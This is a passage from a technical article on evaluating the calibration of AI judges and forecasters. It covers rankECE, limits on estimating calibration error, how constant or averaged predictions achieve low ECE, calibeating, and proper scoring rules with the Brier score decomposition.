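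If the judge can give any value, two claims rarely have exactly the same prediction. RankECE therefore uses neighbors in the list sorted by prediction, since their predictions are nearly equal. Here is the calculation for six invented predictions.

| Stated probability | Correct? | Residual | Product with next residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | no | −0.60 | 0.420 |
| 0.70 | no | −0.70 | −0.175 |
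| 0.75 | yes | 0.25 | −0.200 |
| 0.80 | no | −0.80 | 0.720 |
| 0.90 | no | −0.90 | −0.045 |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.05 | |

The products add up to 0.72, so rankECE is 0.72/6 = 0.12. Its square root, 0.35, is on the same scale as the stated probabilities.

When several predictions are tied, the evaluator can average over every ordering of them. This makes rankECE usable for AI judges that repeat a few round numbers.

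### How close rankECE comes

The expected value of rankECE is never negative and never above the true squared error. The upper bound holds because rankECE multiplies the errors of neighbors, and the product of two numbers is at most the average of their squares. An estimate from a single sample can still be negative or above the true squared error.

The expected shortfall is at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total variation of r, the sum of all its rises and falls between 0 and 1. If a judge's error climbs steadily from −0.1 to 0.1, V is 0.2 and the shortfall with 1,000 items is at most 0.0012. In the previous section's example, where the error alternates between −0.2 and 0.2 for 25 cycles, V is at most 20. With 2,000 items, the expected rankECE is then at least 0.029. The true value is 0.04, and ten bins can show at most 0.016. But rankECE also fails if the error alternates too fast for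 the number of items. With ten cycles per item, its expected value is below 1/200 of the true squared error.

In simulations with smooth, spiky and oscillating errors, rankECE came closer to the true squared error than binned estimates did. Chatterjee and Barber also tested four classifiers that label Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The true error of these classifiers is unknown, so they used a noise-corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference. RankECE again came closer, but this reference misses any errors that cancel inside its bins.

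### Testing for perfect calibration

If a judge is perfectly calibrated, rankECE is approximately normally distributed around zero in large samples. Chatterjee and Barber's test divides √n × rankECE by the square root of the average of p²(1 − p)². The test rejects perfect calibration at the 5% level if the result is above 1.645. With enough data, it detects any fixed miscalibrated judge.

The six predictions give 1.73, just over the threshold. Six items are too few to trust a normal approximation, but an exact calculation over all 64 possible outcomes leads to the same conclusion. A perfectly calibrated judge would get a rankECE of 0.12 or more 4.4% of the time. A second version of the test guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% at any sample size, but it is much more conservative and would require a rankECE above 0.65 here.

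The test is weak against small, steady errors. Suppose a judge makes 2,000 predictions, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all 0.05 too high. The squared error is only 0.0025, while the standard deviation of rankECE is about 0.004, so the test would detect the problem about 15% of the time. An auditor should therefore also compare the mean prediction with the base rate. That difference has a standard deviation of about 0.009, so the comparison would almost always reveal the problem.

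### Why every estimator needs an assumption

The guarantee for rankECE depends on how much the judge's error varies, which the auditor does not know. Chatterjee and Barber show that no cleverer estimator can avoid this, adapting a result by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates. Suppose a judge can give any probability in some interval around c. Then for every estimator of the true squared error, the worst-case gap between its expected value and the truth is at least

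c(1 − c)/2

For c = 0.5 this is 0.125. The sample size does not appear in the formula, so more data cannot reduce the bound.

The proof compares two populations that look the same in any sample. Take predictions close to 0.5:

1. In the first population, each claim is true with the probability stated. The judge is perfectly calibrated, so the squared error is 0.
2. For the second population, draw a huge but finite stock of claims from the first and fix their outcomes for good. No two have the same prediction. At each prediction the claim is now always true or always false, so the squared error is about 0.25.
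3. An auditor who samples 1,000 claims from a stock of a billion has at most a 0.05% chance of drawing any claim twice. Without repeats, the sample looks exactly like one from the first population.
4. An estimator must therefore have almost the same expected value in both cases. The best compromise is 0.125, which is wrong by 0.125 each time.

The predictions may all be different. The auditor then sees only one outcome for each predicted value, and cannot tell from that whether a claim was true by chance or certain to be true.

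An audit can show from data alone that a judge is miscalibrated, since the cautious version of the rankECE test needs no assumption about the error curve. But when the judge's probabilities vary continuously, the audit needs more than data to certify that the true error is small, because a low estimate might come from the second population.

That population is very artificial, since the outcomes flip between neighboring predictions without any pattern. Chatterjee and Barber consider limited variation in the error curve a mild assumption, because standard classifiers tend to learn smooth or steadily rising functions. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) uses the same kind of assumption to derive an upper limit on the error that holds with high probability, which an auditor needs to certify a judge. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*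 (2025) constructs confidence intervals for the absolute error under its own assumptions. *V-ECE* proves that no unbiased estimator exists, and instead estimates the error as the gain from recalibration.

Kumar and colleagues object that nobody can test assumptions about smoothness, and prefer to change the judge's outputs. Their method fits a smooth recalibration map, sorts the map's outputs into equal-mass bins, and replaces each output with the average for its bin. The judge then reports only a fixed list of values, so many predictions coincide and the noise-corrected formula can measure the judge's error without assuming smoothness. Some resolution is lost, but only a little when there are many bins. The guarantee covers only the rounded probabilities, so the people who rely on the judge must receive those too. Language models that state their confidence in a few round numbers already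 report a fixed list of values, so the formula works for them if the auditor has enough answers at each value.

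## How uninformative predictors get perfect calibration scores

A judge that gives every claim the same probability is perfectly calibrated if that probability equals the base rate, even if the judge uses no information about any particular claim. For the ten graded answers, that probability is 0.6. All ten predictions fall in the same bin, wherever the bin edges are, and 60% of the answers are correct, so the ECE is 0.

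Better estimators don't detect this problem, because the true calibration error is also zero. If p equals the base rate b for every claim, conditioning on p = b excludes no claims, so E[Y | p = b] = E[Y] = b. The noise-corrected squared error and rankECE both estimate the true squared calibration error, and their values for the ten answers are −0.027 and −0.024.

The same trick works with several groups. A judge could sort answers by length, topic or coin flip and be calibrated as long as it stated the actual share of correct answers in each group. Sorting by coin flip would still give it no resolution.

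In practice, a judge has to estimate the base rate from earlier data. Its calibration error is then the difference between the earlier rate and the rate in the test data. This difference is small unless conditions have changed.

### The conclave example

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example in which the better forecast has the worse calibration, and credits the underlying point to a 2023 post by Eigil Rischel. One hundred cardinals meet to elect a pope from among themselves, and two forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. The first gives everyone 1%. The second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

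| Forecast | Cardinals | Stated | Share elected | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 100 | 0.01 | 1 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 5 front-runners | 0.10 | 1 of 5 | 0.10 | 0.00500 |
| Second | 95 others | 0.005 | 0 of 95 | 0.005 | 0.00475 |

The first forecast has a calibration error of 0, and the second has an error of about 0.0098. But the second is more useful because it narrows the field to five people, including the winner. The second forecast has the better Brier score.

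Bad luck explains little of the second forecaster's error. Even if each front-runner really had a 10% chance, the error would be 0.00975 if one of them won and 0.01025 if an outsider won. The first forecaster's error is exactly 0 whoever wins, because one cardinal in a hundred always becomes pope.

If the front-runners kept winning half the time, the second forecaster's error would shrink almost to zero over many conclaves, and the two forecasters would be practically tied. With unlimited data, an informative forecaster can at best tie on calibration with one that states the base rate.

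### Replacing a classifier's confidence with a constant

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, compared this trick with real recalibration methods. They took a widely used vision transformer, a neural network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and measured its accuracy on 10,000 images. They then used that accuracy as the model's confidence on each of 40,000 test images. The model's predicted classes didn't change, so its accuracy stayed the same.

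They compared this "mean replacement" with three standard methods. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the observed frequency in its bin, and isotonic regression fits a rising step curve. The figures below are multiplied by 100.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
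|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 24.13 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

Mean replacement has by far the lowest ECE. It also scored 0.18 on an equal-mass version of ECE and on a smoothed version without bins. When every prediction has the same confidence, all these measures reduce to the difference between the model's accuracy on the two sets of images.

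The log loss reveals the trick, but its rise from 56.83 to 144.66 overstates how much was lost by making the confidence constant. Mean replacement supplies no probabilities for the other 999 classes, so Chidambaram and Ge divided the remaining 15% equally among them. A short calculation shows that this even split accounts for about 103 of the 144.66. The constant's log loss would be only about 42 on the yes-or-no claim that the model's first choice is right. Chidambaram and Ge note that AUROC on this claim would also reveal the trick, since a constant always gets 0.5.

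A paper that reported only ECE and accuracy would have ranked mean replacement first. Chidambaram and Ge list influential papers that reported little or nothing else. Guo and colleagues discussed only ECE results in their main text and left log loss to an appendix. A 2021 reassessment by Minderer and colleagues concentrated on accuracy and ECE. In 2019, Thulasidasan and colleagues studied how training on blended images affects calibration, and reported accuracy, ECE and a related measure of overconfidence. Two papers on combining models, by Zhang and colleagues in 2020 and Wen and colleagues in 2021, gave only accuracy, ECE and variants of ECE. Early studies of question-answering language models, by Jiang and colleagues and by Desai and Durrett, gave only accuracy and ECE.

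Chidambaram and Ge do not question these papers' findings, many of which later work confirmed. Nobody suggests that the papers used mean replacement, but their tables could not have ruled it out. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, calls mean replacement an "absurd" modification. Some recent papers acknowledge the problem but still use ECE. For example, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high, but reports ECE as a standard baseline.

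### Language models with nearly constant confidence

Language models can state nearly constant confidence without anyone intending it. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the confidence that models state in words with the confidence in their internal probabilities. One model, Qwen2-VL, was right on 99% of clean images and almost always stated high confidence. The two kinds of confidence looked the same in a reliability diagram, but the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.49 for stated confidence, no better than guessing, and 0.92 for internal confidence. In very dark images, where accuracy collapsed, ECE rose to 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.61 for internal confidence, so even an informative signal can be badly calibrated in new conditions.

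ECE can also hide less extreme differences in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence, the consistency of its answers and a signal taken from inside the model. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, and the difference between the best and worst was well within the margin of error. Yet answer consistency had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The ECEs came from somewhat different sets of questions, so the comparison is not perfectly matched.

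Training can lower ECE without making confidence more informative. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and subtracting the squared error of the model's stated confidence. ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to shift between a few frequently used values so that its average confidence matched its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

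The squared-error penalty rewards a model for separating right answers from wrong ones, so it was not the cause here. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the range of confidence values the model stated before training. The model learns about a confidence value only when it states that value, and fewer than 5% of its initial responses had a confidence below 0.5. When the researchers fine-tuned the model beforehand on examples spread evenly over the confidence range, ECE and AUROC improved under all five training methods they tried.

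### Averaging never raises the measured error

So far, the constant prediction had to match the base rate. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves a stronger result that doesn't require this. For any set of predictions and outcomes, replacing every prediction with the average prediction never increases the measured calibration error and often decreases it. A judge can make this replacement without knowing any of the outcomes.

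The proof for binned ECE takes one line. Let dₖ be the signed gap in bin k, the mean prediction minus the share of true claims, and let wₖ be the bin's weight. Then

Σₖ wₖ |dₖ| ≥ | Σₖ wₖ dₖ | = | mean prediction − base rate |

The left side is the ECE of the original predictions, and the right side is the ECE after averaging, when all the predictions are in one bin. For the ten graded answers, averaging reduces the ECE from 0.195 to 0.025.

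The result also covers two measures designed to avoid the jumps of ECE. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated. Perfectly calibrated predictions have a mean equal to the base rate, so the predictions must move on average by at least the difference between their mean and the base rate. After averaging, moving them by exactly that difference is enough. The smooth calibration error is the largest average error that can be found by weighting the errors with a slowly varying function of the prediction. A constant function is allowed, so this measure also captures the difference between the mean prediction and the base rate.

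Averaging therefore gives an uninformative judge an advantage over an honest judge that knows every probability exactly. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. One judge states them exactly, while another always states 0.5. Without bins, the calibration score compares each of the honest judge's predictions with a single outcome, 0 or 1, so every gap is at least 1/3 and the average is about 0.48, regardless of sample size. The second judge's only error is the chance difference between 0.5 and the observed share of true claims, which averages about 0.013 for 1,000 claims.

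Binning makes the comparison fairer, but the uninformative judge still scores better. With ten equal-width bins and 1,000 claims, the honest judge has an expected ECE of about 0.025, because its predictions are divided among four bins and each bin adds its own noise. A judge that always outputs 0.51 is slightly miscalibrated, but its expected ECE is only about 0.015.

The smooth calibration error has the same problem, as a smaller example shows. Suppose two claims have true probabilities of 25% and 75%. An honest judge, which states those probabilities, has an expected error of 0.234, while a judge that states 50% for both has an expected error of 0.188. Hartline and colleagues construct a measure on which honest reports have the lowest expected error.

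With unlimited data, the honest judge's binned or smooth error would also be zero. Averaging reduces noise, which matters less as the sample grows, so its advantage over a calibrated judge shrinks. But averaging also cancels real errors of opposite sign, so its advantage over a miscalibrated judge may not shrink.

### Calibration without any knowledge

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can become calibrated without knowing the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that this is possible for any sequence of outcomes if the forecaster can randomize.

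A forecaster has to randomize to guarantee good calibration whatever the outcomes are. Suppose a forecaster follows a fixed rule, and an opponent who knows the rule controls the weather. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise, so the calibration error is at least 0.5. If the forecaster picks each forecast partly at random, the opponent can know the odds of each forecast but not which one the forecaster will make.

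Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker".

1. Restrict the forecaster to N evenly spaced probabilities and fix the number of days, T. Each player then has finitely many possible strategies.
2. Suppose for the moment that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including any randomization. Each day the forecaster can work out the chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest permitted value. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the calibration error, and chance adds at most ½√(N/T) on average. With T = N³ days, the total is at most 1/N.
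3. The forecaster thus has a good reply to each strategy of the rainmaker. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite game, if a player can reach some result against each strategy of the opponent, then one randomized strategy guarantees that result in expectation against all of them. So the forecaster can keep the expected error at or below 1/N without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

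The last step is surprising because having a good reply to each strategy does not usually mean that a single reply is good against all of them. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". The paper appeared seven years after the first technical report.

Hart's proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Others have given explicit procedures that use only the record of past forecasts and outcomes. Hart considers the one in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) the simplest.

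Guaranteeing an expected error of 0.1 takes 1,000 days, and guaranteeing 0.01 takes a million, so the theorem has little bearing on an audit with a few hundred questions. These figures are for the worst possible weather, but if the base rate is stable, a forecaster who states the frequency of rain so far will get a low error much sooner. The theorem matters mainly in principle, because it shows that even a long record of good calibration does not prove knowledge.

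### Calibeating

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, compare two forecasters in a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry day. The other forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

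They then ask whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing expertise. The procedures behind the 1998 theorem don't achieve this, because they don't use what the forecaster knows about the weather. Correcting the forecasts is easy in hindsight. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, changing all those forecasts to 40% lowers the average Brier score for those days by the squared gap, 0.3² = 0.09, and keeps the same days grouped together.

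Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can do almost as well without hindsight. Each time the original forecaster says 70%, the new forecaster states how often it has rained after earlier forecasts of 70%. In the long run, the new forecaster's Brier score is lower than the original's by at least the average squared gap, which is the original's calibration error. They call this "calibeating". The guarantee holds for any weather and any forecasts.

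Suppose a forecaster in the place with alternating weather says 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones. These forecasts are poorly calibrated but separate the days perfectly, and the procedure soon turns them into 100% and 0%. If the forecaster instead always says 50%, all the days fall into one group, and the procedure's forecasts stay close to 50%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, determine how much extra loss comes from forecasting without hindsight. For the Brier score, the total extra loss grows in proportion to the number of distinct forecast values and to the logarithm of the number of days, and no method can improve on this rate. Their method groups the days by forecast value and handles each group separately, aiming to do nearly as well as the best fixed prediction for that group.

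The simple procedure isn't necessarily calibrated itself, so someone else could calibeat it in turn. Foster and Hart also give a randomized version that is calibrated. Whether a forecast calibeats a rival depends on the score used. *Proper Calibeating* (2025) describes forecasts that calibeat a rival on the Brier score but not on another score that also rewards honest probabilities.

### Calibration is not accuracy

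By the mid-1980s, philosophers had raised related objections, including that long-run calibration cannot show which of two people has the better opinions. Anyone whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns the outcomes along the way, must be almost certain that they will be calibrated in the long run.

Another objection was that short-run calibration tempts forecasters to ignore evidence. The overall frequency in a large group is often easier to predict than the frequency in the smaller group that the evidence singles out. In the conclave, for example, the share of all cardinals who will become pope is known in advance, but the share of front-runners who will is not. A forecaster who wants a good calibration score therefore has a reason to give every cardinal the same probability.

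*A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) argues that calibration does not measure accuracy. It proposes that accuracy must improve whenever one probability moves closer to the truth and the others stay the same, a requirement that calibration violates. Suppose a judge gives 0.5 to four claims, two of which are true, so its calibration error is 0. The judge then raises its probability for one of the true claims to 0.9. That claim now has a gap of 0.1, and the three claims left at 0.5, only one of which is true, have a gap of 0.17. Weighted by the number of claims, the calibration error rises to 0.15, although the only probability that changed moved closer to the truth.

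Joyce was answering philosophers who gave calibration a much larger role. Bas van Fraassen wrote that it "plays the conceptual role that truth" has elsewhere, and both he and Abner Shimony tried to derive the laws of probability from the possibility of being calibrated. Joyce objects that their derivations need strong assumptions that no one has shown to be requirements of rationality.

Defenders of calibration can reply that it was only ever meant to be one requirement among several. Forecasters usually aim to be as "sharp" as possible, giving probabilities far from the base rate, while staying calibrated. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is calibrated but not sharp. In early work on forecasting, Murphy, and later DeGroot and Fienberg, treated calibration as only one part of the Brier score, alongside a part for how informative the forecasts are. Foster and Hart also say that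 calibration is still useful, even though it cannot identify experts. If the claims a judge rates as 90% likely turn out to be true only 60% of the time, people who take its numbers at face value will make bad decisions, however well it ranks the claims.

This reply is effective against the objection that constant forecasters are calibrated, and it matches the critics' advice. Chidambaram and Ge want papers to report log loss or the Brier score beside any calibration error, and Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, log loss and calibration for AI forecasters. The reply is not effective against the objection from Hartline and colleagues, because the standard measures can give an honest judge a worse result than one that has averaged its predictions, even when calibration is only one of several requirements. Developers who select or train a judge partly for low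 ECE therefore still push it toward averaging its predictions.

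## Proper scoring rules and the calibration part inside them

The Brier score and log loss are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities. Part of each score measures calibration, and an auditor can estimate that part without bins.

### Why honest reports score best

Suppose a claim has probability q of being true and the judge states p. A scoring rule is proper if no other p has a better expected score than p = q, and strictly proper if every other p has a worse one. The Brier score for the claim is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is

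q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The judge cannot influence the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that the expected penalty for misstating a probability depends only on the size of the error. Stating a probability 0.1 too high or too low adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever q is.

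For log loss, the expected extra loss from stating p instead of q is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≥ (q − p) + (p − q) = 0

The inequality follows from ln x ≥ 1 − 1/x, with equality only at x = 1. The extra loss is therefore zero only when p = q.

Some intuitive scores are not proper. The expected absolute difference between p and the outcome is q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p, so the best report is always 0 or 1 unless q is 0.5. If a judge's actual probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. Accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper. For the same judge, reporting 0.7 gives the best expected accuracy, but so does reporting 0.51 or 0.99.

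### Confident errors

The Brier score and log loss differ most when a judge is nearly certain and wrong. If a judge gives a false claim a probability of 0.99, its Brier score for that claim is 0.98 and its log loss is 4.6. At 0.999999, the Brier score rises only to 1.00, but the log loss rises to 13.8.

The difference can change which forecast looks better. Hoessly considers an event with a true probability of 0.1 and compares forecasts of 0 and 0.25. The table also includes log loss and two other forecasts.

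| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0.398 |
| 0.001 | 0.0998 | 0.692 |
| 0 | 0.1000 | infinite |

If an event's true probability is 0.1, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.25, because 0 is closer to 0.1. Log loss ranks the two forecasts the other way, because the expected loss is infinite for a forecast of 0 and finite for 0.25.

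Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, explain the difference between log loss and the Brier score through decisions. Suppose people act on a claim when its probability exceeds some threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Both scores average the harm from mistaken decisions over all thresholds, but the Brier score gives less weight than log loss to thresholds near 0 and 1. Those thresholds matter when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, so Ferrer and Ramos recommend log loss for high-stakes uses. In one of their simulations, an overconfident classifier and a perfectly calibrated one with a harder task had the same log loss, but the overconfident one had the better Brier score.

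Log loss is awkward for AI judges that state probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, because one error made with that certainty makes the average infinite. Evaluators can replace 0 with a small number, but that number determines the penalty, which is 4.6 per error with 0.01 and 6.9 with 0.001. Evaluators should therefore report the number they used when they publish a log loss.

### The three parts of the Brier score

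Take all the claims to which a judge gives probability v, and let c be the share of them that are true. The calculation that proved propriety also gives the average Brier score of this group, with v in place of p and c in place of q:

E[(v − Y)² | p = v] = (v − c)² + c(1 − c)

Now average over all the groups. The average of c is the base rate b, so the average of c(1 − c) is b minus the average of c², which equals b(1 − b) − Var(c). This gives the split that Murphy published in 1973:

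Brier score = b(1 − b) − Var(c) + E[(v − c)²]

The first term, uncertainty, depends only on the claims. The second, resolution, is the variance of the actual frequencies across the groups. The third, miscalibration, is the true squared calibration error.

In the conclave example, the base rate is 0.01, so the uncertainty is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The informed forecaster gave 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95 cardinals. The resolution of this forecast is 0.05 × 0.19² + 0.95 × 0.01² = 0.0019, and its miscalibration is 0.05 × 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.005² = 0.0005.

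| Forecast | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Informed | 0.0099 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 |

The informed forecaster loses on calibration but gains almost four times as much on resolution, so the ranking reverses. A single conclave is still weak evidence, because if an outsider had won, the informed forecaster would have scored 0.0104 and come second. If a front-runner wins half the time, the informed forecaster's expected score is 0.0095, better than the base rate's 0.0099.

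A calibrated judge's Brier score is the uncertainty minus the resolution, and resolution is never negative. The base-rate forecast therefore has the worst expected Brier score of any calibrated forecast, even though its calibration error is zero. Chidambaram and Ge prove this for a wide class of proper scores that includes log loss.

### The split is only approximate with bins

The formula uses the share of true claims at each stated probability. If all predictions differ, every share is 0 or 1, and the resolution equals the uncertainty, as if the judge separated true from false claims perfectly. Evaluators therefore usually compute the terms from bins, replacing v with the mean prediction in each bin. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) writes this version with an equals sign, but it is exact only when all predictions in a bin are the same.

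For the ten graded answers in five equal-width bins, the terms add up to 0.240 − 0.065 + 0.046 = 0.221, while the Brier score is 0.199. The difference of −0.022 arises because predictions vary within bins. Their average within-bin variance adds 0.002 to the score. True claims also tend to have higher predictions than false ones in the same bin, and this extra resolution, which the binned terms miss, subtracts twice the covariance between predictions and outcomes, or 0.024.

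Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, measured the residual with ten equal-width bins. They compared the confidence that two reasoning models stated in words with the output of a probe, a linear model that estimates from a network's internal activations whether its answer is right. For the probe, the binned terms matched the Brier score to within 0.001. For stated confidence, they report a residual of 0.003 to 0.006, but it reaches 0.017 in their table, where the binned terms give 0.207 − 0.023 + 0.249 = 0.433 and the Brier score is 0.416.

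Residuals of this size do not affect their main comparison. For Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.184, with a miscalibration of 0.052 and a resolution of 0.059. The probe scored 0.081, with a miscalibration of 0.001 and a resolution of 0.116. Perfectly recalibrating the stated confidence would lower its score only to about 0.13. The rest of the probe's advantage comes from better separating right answers from wrong ones.

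### Proper calibration errors

Every proper score has a calibration part, which is the expected extra loss from stating v when the actual frequency is c, averaged over the judge's predictions. This extra loss is a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it is (v − c)², and for log loss it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expression in the proof above. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, call the average a proper calibration error. If the score is strictly proper, this error is zero only for a calibrated judge.

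Ordinary calibration error, which averages the absolute gaps between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, is not the calibration part of any proper score. Ferrer and Ramos show this with a property of Bregman divergences. Suppose three equally large groups of claims have actual frequencies of 0, 0 and 1, and a judge must give them all the same probability. The average of any Bregman divergence is smallest when that probability is the mean, 1/3, but the average absolute gap is smallest at the median, 0. Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend reporting squared calibration error beside the Brier score, because it is the calibration part of that score.

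Gruber and Buettner note that proper calibration errors have no unbiased estimator in general, but the scores themselves do, because a score is a plain average over claims.

First, the Brier score sets an upper limit on calibration error. The score is the squared calibration error plus the average of c(1 − c), which cannot be negative. The squared calibration error is therefore at most the Brier score, and the average calibration error is at most its square root. For example, a judge with a long-run Brier score of 0.01 has an average calibration error of at most 0.10, however its errors vary. The limit is useful only for judges that are nearly always right and confident. A calibrated judge that always states 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so its limit is 0.5 although its true calibration error is 0.

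The second use is to measure improvement. If a recalibration map never sends two different probabilities to the same value, the groups of claims stay the same, and so do the uncertainty and the resolution. Any change in the Brier score is then a change in miscalibration, which the auditor can estimate without bias. Gruber and Buettner tested this on image classifiers with test sets of different sizes. For most of the common calibration measures, the estimated improvement depended on the test set's size, and with few images some suggested that recalibration had made calibration worse. An estimate based on the square root of the Brier score was stable across sizes.

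### Calibration loss

The same idea can be used to measure miscalibration. The judge from the first section gives 0.3 to 40% of claims, of which 20% are true, and 0.8 to the other 60%, of which 65% are true. Its Brier score is 0.218. Changing 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.65 lowers the score to 0.2005. The drop of 0.0175 is exactly the miscalibration term, because no other recalibration gives a lower score.

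With real data, nobody knows the best map. Ferrer and Ramos propose a procedure they call calibration loss:

1. Fit a recalibration map on data that the judge was not trained on.
2. Compute a proper score for the judge's raw probabilities on separate test data.
3. Apply the map to those probabilities and compute the score again.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.

With little data, the auditor can split the test set into parts and recalibrate each part with a map fitted on the others. Dividing the reduction in loss by the raw loss gives the share of the loss that recalibration would remove. This share is easier to interpret than an ECE, and an auditor who finds miscalibration already has a map that reduces it.

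Ferrer and Ramos recalibrated probabilities using a map with a few parameters, which makes them more or less extreme and shifts them toward some classes. They tested it on GPT-2, an early language model, classifying the sentiment of text with four examples in the prompt. Its log loss was 7% worse than that of a constant base-rate forecast, and recalibration reduced the loss by 62%. For one voice-comparison system, recalibration removed more than 99% of the log loss, although the ECE was only 0.086.

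The measured calibration loss depends on the map, which can be too simple to detect a problem or so flexible that it overfits. Temperature scaling, for example, failed to reveal the full miscalibration of a simulated classifier that assumed the wrong base rates, because it cannot shift probabilities toward one class. In a simulation with 400 items, histogram binning overfitted and made perfectly calibrated probabilities worse on held-out data, so the calibration loss was negative. When Ferrer and Ramos fitted and tested histogram binning on the same items, the loss indicated a calibration problem that did not exist.

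The ten graded answers show how large this effect can be. The rising step curve that fits them best gives 0 to the two lowest predictions, 2/3 to the middle six and 1 to the top two. It lowers the Brier score from 0.199 to 0.133, but fitting a curve to the same ten outcomes used for scoring would lower almost any judge's score. If the curve gave probability 0 to a new answer that was correct, the log loss would be infinite. Histogram binning and isotonic regression both had infinite log loss in Chidambaram and Ge's comparison, even with 10,000 images for fitting.

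Ferrer and Ramos conclude that developers should use calibration measures only to decide whether a system needs recalibration, and should compare systems by proper scores alone. One of their image classifiers had a lower log loss than another that had been recalibrated, even though about 20% of the first classifier's loss came from miscalibration. This is a good argument for using proper scores alone to choose between finished systems, when the score reflects how people will use the probabilities. But an auditor who wants to know why a judge scores badly still needs the calibration part, since recalibrating a judge usually takes much less work than building one with better resolution.

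### Extending the idea to absolute gaps

Calibration loss with a single proper score cannot estimate the ordinary calibration error, since no such score has the absolute gap as its calibration part. *V-ECE* solves this by using a different proper score for each stated probability. For yes-or-no claims, the resulting estimator is simple:

Estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)

Here sᵢ is +1 if the recalibration map raises the prediction pᵢ, −1 if the map lowers it, and 0 if pᵢ is unchanged. The evaluator fits the map on other claims, so sᵢ does not depend on the outcome yᵢ.

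Among claims with stated probability v and actual frequency c, the average of yᵢ − pᵢ is c − v. Multiplying by s gives the full gap |c − v| if the map moves v in the right direction, −|c − v| if it moves v the wrong way, and 0 if it does not move v. A poor map can therefore make the expected estimate smaller than the true error, but not larger.

For the judge that uses 0.3 and 0.8, any map that lowers both values gives the true error, 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13, even if it lowers 0.3 much too far, to 0.05. A map that wrongly raises 0.3 and lowers 0.8 gives an estimate of only 0.05. For squared error, the size of each change also matters, because the estimate falls short by the average squared distance between the map's output and the actual frequency. Changing 0.3 to 0.05 would make the Brier score for those claims worse.

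Binned ECE fits the same formula, with one direction for each bin, chosen after seeing that bin's outcomes so that its contribution is always positive. This is why noise raises ECE. With held-out data, noise can give the map the wrong direction, but that lowers the estimate.

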